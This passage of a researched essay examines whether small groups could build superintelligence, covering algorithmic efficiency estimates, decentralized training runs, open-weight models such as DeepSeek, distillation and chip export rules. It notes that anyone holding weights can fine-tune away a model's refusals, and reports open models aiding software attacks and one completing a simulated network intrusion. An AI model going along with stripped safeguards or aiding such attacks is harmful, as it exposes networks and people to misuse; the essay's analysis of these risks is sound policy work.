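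That comes to a wait of about 7.8 years if *g* is 3, 3.7 years if it is 10, and 2.1 years if it is 60. The run then takes another year. Buying a second set of sixteen chips shortens the wait by only ln(2) ÷ ln(*g*) years, which is about seven and a half months at *g* = 3 and two months at *g* = 60.

Chips also get cheaper. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. At that rate, a project that kept its $800,000 and bought its chips at the end of the wait would wait 5.9, 3.2 or 1.9 years.

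According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the computing used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for the 3.7 years the small project would need to catch up with today's frontier, frontier runs would by then be nearly 400 times as large. The chip supply is growing fast enough to make some such increase plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and enough for 125,000 clusters of sixteen.

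The small project falls further behind each year. A frontier run next year would take five times as much computing as one today, while a fixed budget would buy only 1.4 times as much. The delay before the project could copy the frontier model is therefore longer for next year's model than for this year's, by about eleven months at *g* = 3, six at *g* = 10 and three or four at *g* = 60.

The small project could still be dangerous. If a fixed amount of computing is enough for superintelligence, the project will eventually reach that amount, however far ahead the others are. But the large companies will have reached it years earlier unless something has held them back. The assumption that 10²⁷ FLOP is anywhere near enough is also a guess. If superintelligence takes a thousand times more, the wait grows by another 6.3, 3 or 1.7 years.

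### How fast the computing needed falls

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the published range for *g* as 3 to 60. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the post-training that makes the model a useful assistant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three figures near that end: a halving of the computing needed every eight months, a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 times a year based on the prices of open models. However, those are prices for running models, and the waiting time depends on the computing needed to train them.

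The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. At each score level, he selected the models that used less training computing than any earlier model and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the computing needed for that level fell. The weighted average of the slopes is a 57-fold fall per year, which he rounds to 60, but the median is 16. After looking at other studies, he expects a figure of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

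The slopes for single levels run from 2 to about 30,000, which one commenter took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that the high average came from two models widely thought wasteful, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, since almost anything looks efficient next to them. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44, with the same median, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The estimate is still open to the objection that newer models get more practice at benchmarks and that many of them reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

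Scher and the commenter still made similar forecasts. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in September 2025 that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later somebody would reach about the same score with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the commenter expected 3 × 10²³. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in twelve to eighteen months. If either forecast was right, a small company with good enough engineers could now train a roughly equal model on a cluster that fits in a basement.

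Ho's estimate has since risen well above 3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 2 and 50, and says the guess might change from day to day. The rate is hard to measure because companies often do not disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend on them for long. Some of the statistics are also doubtful. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the result too high or too low, with true growth perhaps nine times slower. A simple comparison gives 2 to 5 times a year, in the lower part of Ho's range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

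Much of the disagreement is about what *g* should measure. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They estimated the computing used to train each model as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training computing, release date and developer.

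Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or a little over 3 times a year. The least computing needed to reach a low score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell faster. Among the ten major developers, it fell 50-fold in just over two years, or about 6 times a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60 times a year. Both ends of the published range therefore come from the same set of models.

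The figure for shared progress seems the best guide for an outsider, who gets a company's private methods only when they leak. Mertens and colleagues found that private methods contributed about as much as shared ones to models that need little computing. The major developers all got more from their computing than the average small developer, about twice as much in DeepSeek's case and sixty times as much in Microsoft's. The 8,000-fold fall shows that an occasional small team does extremely well, but at a score that the best models passed in January 2023. Among the best models, computing accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, so better methods have so far been a good substitute for chips only below the frontier.

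Much of the gain may not come from algorithms. Ho doubts that they explain a tenfold improvement every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would then differ a million-fold in efficiency despite having fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better training data explains a large part of the gain. Companies spend billions of dollars on data and use large models to write training material for small ones or to teach them directly, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities and took 3% of the computing.

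Distillation lets a developer catch up with little compute, but only after someone else has trained the larger model. A developer who depends on it can follow the frontier closely and still be unable to pass it. A commenter on Scher's essay concluded that the fast rates are less alarming for governance if distillation explains them. That seems right for the risk that an outsider builds the first superintelligence, but not for the risk that outsiders build the second or the hundredth, which is mostly what the argument from many builders is about.

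All these estimates come from years in which people did most of the research. If AIs took it over, *g* might rise far above 60. Ho sees about a 15% chance that automated research would then yield a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. At that rate, the sixteen-chip project would wait less than nine months if it learned the new methods as they appeared. Ho considers slower progress more likely because many ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones, so researchers often need a large run to tell whether an idea works.

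### Gains that appear only at large scale

A small project may also miss some of the measured progress because newer designs can offer less of an advantage in small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, the first author of *Meek Models*, and other researchers at MIT compared transformers with an older kind of network, the LSTM, using varying amounts of computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to match the better predictions of larger transformer runs.

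*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extends the curves to 10²³ FLOP and finds a total gain since the LSTM of more than 20,000-fold. Two changes account for most of it: the transformer, and a later correction to the balance between model size and the amount of data. The other inventions tested gave less than a tenfold gain together, which was under a tenth of the total improvement.

Some of the gains that seem to come from new ideas may therefore come from two old ones, which helped more as companies trained larger models. A project that cannot enlarge its runs would miss that increase. Ho calculates that the study's results imply a gain of 2.23 times a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, which is close to what sixteen chips deliver. At that rate, the wait is 10.6 years.

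The figure for 10²³ FLOP is a bold extrapolation, because the largest experiments used 10¹⁸, five orders of magnitude less. The researchers also relied on other people's work to estimate the gains from better data, and they left out post-training. Ho points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale. The safest conclusion is that *g* is lower for someone who trains only small models than for the field as a whole, but nobody has measured how much lower at realistic sizes.

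### Whether cheap models catch up anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models* that an outsider need not match the leaders' computing, because each further increase buys less. They judge a model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, and assume that a run of *C* FLOP achieves a loss of

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes. They then compare two developers. One spends $1,000 on every model, year after year. The other also begins with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP, but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips, at 1.4 times a year, and from better methods, at 2.8 times. The poor developer's effective computing therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the rich one's 14-fold, and after *t* years the difference in loss is

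1070 × [(10²⁰ × 3.9*ᵗ*)^(−0.155) − (10²⁰ × 14*ᵗ*)^(−0.155)]

With these numbers, the difference rises to about 0.20 in a little over three years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, even though the rich developer is by then spending billions of times as much. By the same formula, a year of training on the sixteen chips would reach a loss of 1.96, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would reach 1.77.

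Whether a difference of 0.19 is small depends on the task. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 90% of the time and another 80%. Their scores on single questions are similar, but the first would complete a twenty-step job 12% of the time and the second 1%. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they converted loss into test scores. The more correct answers a task needs in a row, the longer the large developer keeps its advantage. A superintelligence would have to carry out very long tasks.

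Their data on training are also inconclusive. They lacked compute figures, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute, and the gap between small models and the best ones appeared constant or widening. They saw clear convergence only among models that cost about the same to run, at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. That convergence helps an outsider who runs somebody else's model much more than one who trains a new one.

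A bigger difficulty is that the two developers converge only because both approach the same limit, the best possible prediction of human text. Byrnes expects this kind of imitation to stall. Gundlach and colleagues accept that AI can far exceed people by other means, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but they are unsure whether their conclusion holds there. Their analysis gives good reason to expect that cheaply trained models that imitate human text will become very capable, but little reason to expect that one of them will become superintelligent.

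Neil Thompson is an author of both *Meek Models* and the study of 809 models. The two papers can be reconciled because access to computing power can determine who has the best model at any moment, even as ordinary models become good enough for most purposes.

### Why training needs fast links

A group that cannot buy enough chips might borrow them from the many people who own a few suitable chips each. The obstacle to combining these chips is communication between them.

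In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After each batch, each site calculates how it would adjust every parameter. The sites then average their adjustments and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. Inside a data centre, special cables carry this traffic at hundreds of gigabits per second, while a home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that a single exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over such a connection. Training the model took about 235,000 exchanges, so training it over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

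Sites that train a model together can save most of the time they spend communicating by exchanging data less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes four seconds to calculate and an exchange takes sixty. The chips are busy only 6.25% of the time if the sites communicate after every batch, but more than 97% of the time if they communicate after every 500 batches, which is about 33 minutes of calculation.

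Crudely averaging copies of a model trained at separate sites destroys some of what each has learned, because the copies drift apart during training. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method that avoids most of this damage. It uses two optimisers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into adjustments. The first updates each site's copy after every batch, as in ordinary training. After as many as 500 batches, the sites average how far their copies have moved from the common starting point, and the second optimiser uses that average to update the shared model. Every site then starts again from the updated model.

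Other techniques make each exchange smaller. The sites can round their adjustments to fewer digits, or send only the largest ones and save the rest for a later exchange.

The losses increase with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern holds, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This is a serious disadvantage, but a group with no other way to get the computing might accept it.

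Data parallelism also requires every site to have enough memory for the whole model. Some groups instead give each machine a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next, so owners of gaming chips can help train a model too large to fit on one chip.

### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest training run of this kind. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a more powerful successor to the H100. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold, so the chips were busy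 about 94.5% of the time.

The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about two years and five months. A frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 2,100 times as much.

Strangers who join a training run can also sabotage it or pretend to work. Lidin and colleagues used a program to test a sample of the updates on small amounts of data and see whether each improved the model, and they rewarded useful contributors through a blockchain. To catch copying, the program also checked whether an update improved the model more on the participant's assigned data than on other data.

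Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, another broad test of knowledge, against Llama's 65.6%, and did somewhat worse on tests of common sense. Meta used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama. So the computing needed for this level of ability fell by less than half in more than two and a half years, while even *g* = 3 would predict a more than fifteenfold drop. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different data. The chat version of Covenant-72B was also clearly better than Llama's at mathematics (26.3% against 10.7% on one test). But the comparison suggests that small groups do not automatically get the efficiency gains that researchers measure in the best models.

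Owners of gaming chips have managed less. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. No participant held the complete model. By the same formula, the run took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/39,000 of a frontier run. Nineteen H100s at 40% of full speed could have done the same work in 40 days. A group that can raise $1 million would find it easier to get a few servers than to recruit hundreds of volunteers.

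### How large a scattered run could become

Kryś and colleagues offer Folding@home as a guide to how much computing power volunteers might provide, though they do not estimate the largest possible training run. Volunteers lent that project their computers to simulate proteins, and at its peak it had about 280,000 graphics chips. They warn that training is a different kind of work, so the project's raw speed does not carry over directly. They also expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any technique that helps a scattered network and can more easily afford chips with enough fast memory.

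Epoch AI estimates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. It also estimates that the machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and that the same money would buy an AI data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin may be a better precedent than Folding@home because it pays its participants, as the Covenant run did. But somebody has to provide the money, and it is hard to earn back from a model that anyone can download.

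The waiting-time formula shows how much a larger network would matter.

| Project | FLOP | Shortfall from 10²⁷ | Wait at *g* = 3 | Wait at *g* = 10 | Wait at *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's volunteers, 40 days | 2.6 × 10²² | 39,000-fold | 9.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixteen H100s, one year | 2 × 10²³ | 5,000-fold | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,100-fold | 7.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
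| Network like Folding@home, 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 50-fold | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

The last row is optimistic. If efficiency keeps falling as sites are added, as it did between one and eight sites, a network of 280,000 would waste more than 90% of its computing power, and the waits would lengthen to 5.8, 2.8 and 1.6 years.

The compute used in scattered training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, while that of frontier runs grew fivefold. At those rates, scattered runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can find enough computing power to do so this decade. More recent growth supports this doubt. INTELLECT-1, one of the largest scattered runs of 2024, used 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much about fifteen months later. That is roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. In 2025, Kryś and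 colleagues noted that start-ups in the field hoped to match o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, by the end of the year. The largest run reported the following March produced a model equal to Llama 2.

Post-training may suit scattered computers better. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the model is then updated. Kryś and colleagues say that a model may run a thousand times as many passes to produce attempts as to learn from them. Machines on slow connections can produce the attempts because they need to send back only text and scores. One high-end Apple desktop has enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way to train an existing model of 32 billion parameters further. Later tests suggested that the result,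 INTELLECT-2, was worse than the original model, though the training recipe may be at fault rather than the scattered machines. If such methods improve, an outsider would most naturally start with a model that somebody else has published.

An accident in a scattered run would be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe a possible network in which the machines coordinate among themselves, new ones join without anyone's permission, and training continues when some drop out. Nobody could switch it off, and nobody would clearly be responsible for it. No training network had gone that far by mid-2025, but several start-ups were aiming for it. But organizers who depend on strangers have to advertise for them, while a small company with its own sixteen chips doesn't have to tell anyone about its run. The Covenant team recruited on a public blockchain and published intermediate versions of its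 model, so anyone could have tested them during the run.

Such a company could also run an existing frontier model instead of training one. Barnett points out that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

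## Commercial laboratories that publish their models

A small developer doesn't have to train a strong model, because several companies publish the weights (parameters) of theirs for free. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it. DeepSeek, which few people outside the field had heard of before January 2025, made this practice famous.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into small parts and sends each token through a few of them. The chips have to hold every part in memory but compute only a few for each token, so the model costs far less to train and run than its size suggests.

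DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The main stage took less than two months. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, at an assumed rent of $2 each. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which is less than a sixth of what GPT-4 took. DeepSeek reported scores comparable to those of GPT-4o, a later and better OpenAI model.

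The $5.6 million figure leaves out most of the cost of becoming such a company. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and trial runs, and the figure is based on the price of renting chips, so it doesn't include salaries. Buying the chips would also have cost much more than renting them. 2,048 H100s would cost about $100 million at roughly $50,000 per chip, the price implied by Rahman's figure for small clusters.

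Some people doubted the chip-hours as well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked them with general formulas for training costs and predicted about 2.5 million, close to DeepSeek's own number. Meta had spent 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, which did no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). (That Llama is one of the two models that a commenter on Scher's essay considered wasteful, so the comparison flatters DeepSeek.)

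In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3's base model further in reasoning. A later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of this extra training at $294,000. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

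DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Its progress was public, but it still surprised people because they had not been paying attention. The same thing happened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that US policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates of a US lead of six to twelve months. A company that published nothing until it had finished could presumably have got as far as DeepSeek with even less notice.

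DeepSeek has published little safety work. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments, drafted by an industry association, to test their models for risks. The R1 paper describes a late training stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, and the version published in *Nature* in September 2025 adds a safety report. DeepSeek rated R1 by itself as moderately safe, about as safe as GPT-4o, and warned that further training could undo its protections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much stronger model, has sections on Chinese writing, search and programming but none on safety. In outside testing, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's earlier models.

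DeepSeek is therefore a borderline case of an unofficial developer. It has signed commitments, and at least one government tests its models, but it has disclosed little about how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

### Running a model that somebody else trained

The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small project with sixteen H100s would need 48 years to repeat that training, but it could run the finished model today.

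Generating one token with V4 takes about two operations per active parameter, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP. Training V4 therefore took as much computing as generating a hundred trillion tokens. Memory is a tighter limit than speed, because the chips must hold all 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, so the whole model is roughly 0.8 terabytes. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 1.28 terabytes, which is enough to hold it. The files fit on an ordinary drive.

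Altering a model is also cheap. DeepSeek spent only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on post-training, which it priced at $10,000. Sixteen chips could do that much work in thirteen days. During post-training, a model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals and rewards for them. Anyone with the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The download does not include the filters that a company runs around its own service, and the company cannot close a user's account or recall a copy. The Decoder quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

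In the calculation about many builders, open weights raise the number of people who can work on a very capable system from the few who can train one to everyone who can rent sixteen chips. They also make the builders' failures less independent, because a hidden flaw in V4 would be in every system built from it unless further training happened to remove it.

It is less clear how much a small developer could add. To turn a published model into a superintelligence before anyone else, the developer would have to find an improvement that the model's makers had missed, even though the makers have far more chips for experiments. Connecting the model to tools and letting it work as an agent costs little, but thousands of other people are trying that. Starting from a published model helps very little if reaching superintelligence will take more computing than has been used so far, but if a simple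 change that needs little computing would be enough, open weights let many more people look for it.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation can spread a model's abilities without anyone publishing its weights. In the simplest version, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. Any customer with access to the teacher can try this.

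A developer who has the teacher's weights can do better, by using the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token instead of only the token it chose. DeepSeek built V4 partly this way. It first trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The student writes some text, and at each token the training reduces

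*D* = Σ *s*(*x*) × ln[*s*(*x*) ÷ *t*(*x*)]

where *s*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *x*. *D* is zero when the two agree. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 50% each. *D* is then about 0.51, and the term that pushes it up belongs to the token that the student likes much more than the teacher does. So the student learns above all to stop writing what the teacher would not.

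V3 got some of its reasoning ability by distillation from a model in the R1 series. The $10,000 for V3's post-training almost certainly doesn't include the cost of training that model, given what DeepSeek later reported for R1.

American companies say that others distill their models without permission. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. The explanation is plausible because US companies' public models refuse many hacking requests and so leave few answers to copy, but the distillation remains an allegation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers better evidence of dependence on distillation. It cites an unnamed source who says that the Chinese company Z.ai has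 had to delay its next model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation have improved.

### How far behind the open models are

The most recent measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

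Epoch AI measured how far the best open model lagged behind the best model in the world on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with. In an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

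Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The leading closed companies also do not always release their best models, and the comparison leaves out unreleased models.

V4 illustrates the first problem. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI (2026) found that V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection. V4 scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

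The lag in hacking ability is also longer than Raschka's figure. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in earlier tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found no further narrowing. Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at one kind of web programming, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it behind the best closed models at hacking. The test supplied 41 known software flaws and asked for working attacks. K3 never managed the most serious kind, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average.

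Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of task that a model can complete. It finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely for developers who rely partly on distillation, which can't take a model far past the one it learns from.

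A lag of three to eight months is short compared with the years a sixteen-chip project would need to train an equal model. If a careful company builds a dangerous system and keeps it locked up, it may have only those few months, plus any lead its unreleased models give it, before people can download something similar. This assumes that somebody will still be willing and able to publish such a model.

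### What chip restrictions do to the publishers

DeepSeek's chief executive once said that the company's problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. At the time, Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to require licences for large amounts of this rented computing power. According to The Business Times' unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, and GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027. Tencent has also announced a delay to its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

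Companies that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate the harm, though they are unlikely to invent a delay to a flagship model, because it would embarrass them. They are also looking for ways around the shortage. Z.ai says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026) describes this plan as a gamble, because the hard part is making 10,000 chips communicate and recover from faults, and expects that the outcome will not be fully clear before 2028.

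Chip restrictions affect unofficial developers mainly by slowing the companies that produce new open models, so everyone who depends on those models waits longer. The restrictions don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and a project with sixteen chips is too small for them to hinder.

The laboratories may also stop publishing their models, by choice or because a government requires it. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before frontier models are shared abroad. Under the draft, the ministry would approve open releases automatically, but it could tighten the procedure later.

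### Small models and deliberate misuse

An open model the size of V4 still needs a small cluster to run. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks to track how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

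He then estimated how much computing power various crimes would take. He took real cases, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam that cost companies millions of dollars, and divided each into tasks such as writing a post, cloning a voice or producing an image. He measured how much of the computing power of a V100, an old Nvidia chip, each task needs, and varied the assumptions to get a range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had enough computing power for the upper end of every range.

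Puri concludes that rules based on computing power cannot stop such campaigns. Common legitimate work, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, needs more computing power than the campaigns do, so a threshold low enough to stop the criminals would also stop hospitals and shops. He acknowledges that his estimate assumes models this small are good enough to carry out the crimes, and that the evidence for this is incomplete. The best model in his data averaged only 52% on the benchmarks, and developers may have tuned their models to those tests.

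His subject is misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the AI obeys. With an accidental superintelligence, nobody would have wanted the harm and nobody could direct the AI. The two dangers also require very different levels of ability. A model that writes convincing scam emails may be nowhere near superintelligence, so the fact that such crimes are cheap is not evidence that superintelligence will be.

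Puri's figures matter for accidents because, if the model size needed for a given ability keeps falling, a dangerous system that first appears in a data centre will later fit on hardware that no authority could realistically count. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

### The case for open development

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) argues that openness makes AI safer, and describes the authors' own open-source project, OpenCog, which aims at AGI. Goertzel and Pitt invoke the open-source programming rule of thumb that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A closed project gets less criticism, they argue, because outside theorists cannot look for flaws in a design they have never seen. Secrecy also gives less protection than it seems to, since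 somebody could seize the project by force, corrupt its leaders or persuade a member to defect. Goertzel and Pitt distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, however good their members are.

They offer all this as intuition and don't present either approach as a complete solution. They concede that a malicious group could copy an open project, but point out that terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, because people with the skill to turn it into working systems rarely join such groups.

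Outsiders have since inspected open models and learned things that the developers might not have volunteered. They could check the cost of V3 because DeepSeek had published the design and the amount of data. CAISI ran V4 on its own choice of chips, reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, and then showed that V4 was weaker than DeepSeek's selection of tests implied. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it found that the model would help write software attacks and refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. It also found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models.

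These tests show what a model does in the situations the testers thought of, but not what it would do in others or why. The rule about eyeballs comes from software, where a reader can follow the source code line by line. A model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what its goals are by reading them. The training data might explain more, but Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full recipe for its data. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Goertzel and Pitt had in mind that kind of openness, which DeepSeek does not practise.

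Releasing a corrected version is also less effective for open models than for open-source software. Users of open-source software install a bug fix because they want it, but a person who has removed an open model's safeguards has no reason to switch when the developer releases a safer version.

Closed models get some inspection too. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they also tested the American companies' models with the safeguards off. So governments can examine a model before its release if the company cooperates. The advantage of openness is that nobody needs the company's cooperation, and independent researchers can take part.

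The observation about terrorists is less true now than it was in 2012, when published knowledge was useful only to people who could already build things with it. A downloaded model supplies much of the skill. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though nobody was defending the network. Open models also help defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

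For preventing accidents, the timing of inspection matters more than its quality. Outsiders can inspect a model only once its developer publishes it, usually after training is over. In Byrnes's scenario, the system would become superhuman before its developer had anything to publish. Openness could prevent an accident only if developers released versions throughout training, as the Covenant team did, and if the model's abilities grew slowly enough for outsiders to test each version before the next.

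## Advanced AI that emerges from many companies' agents

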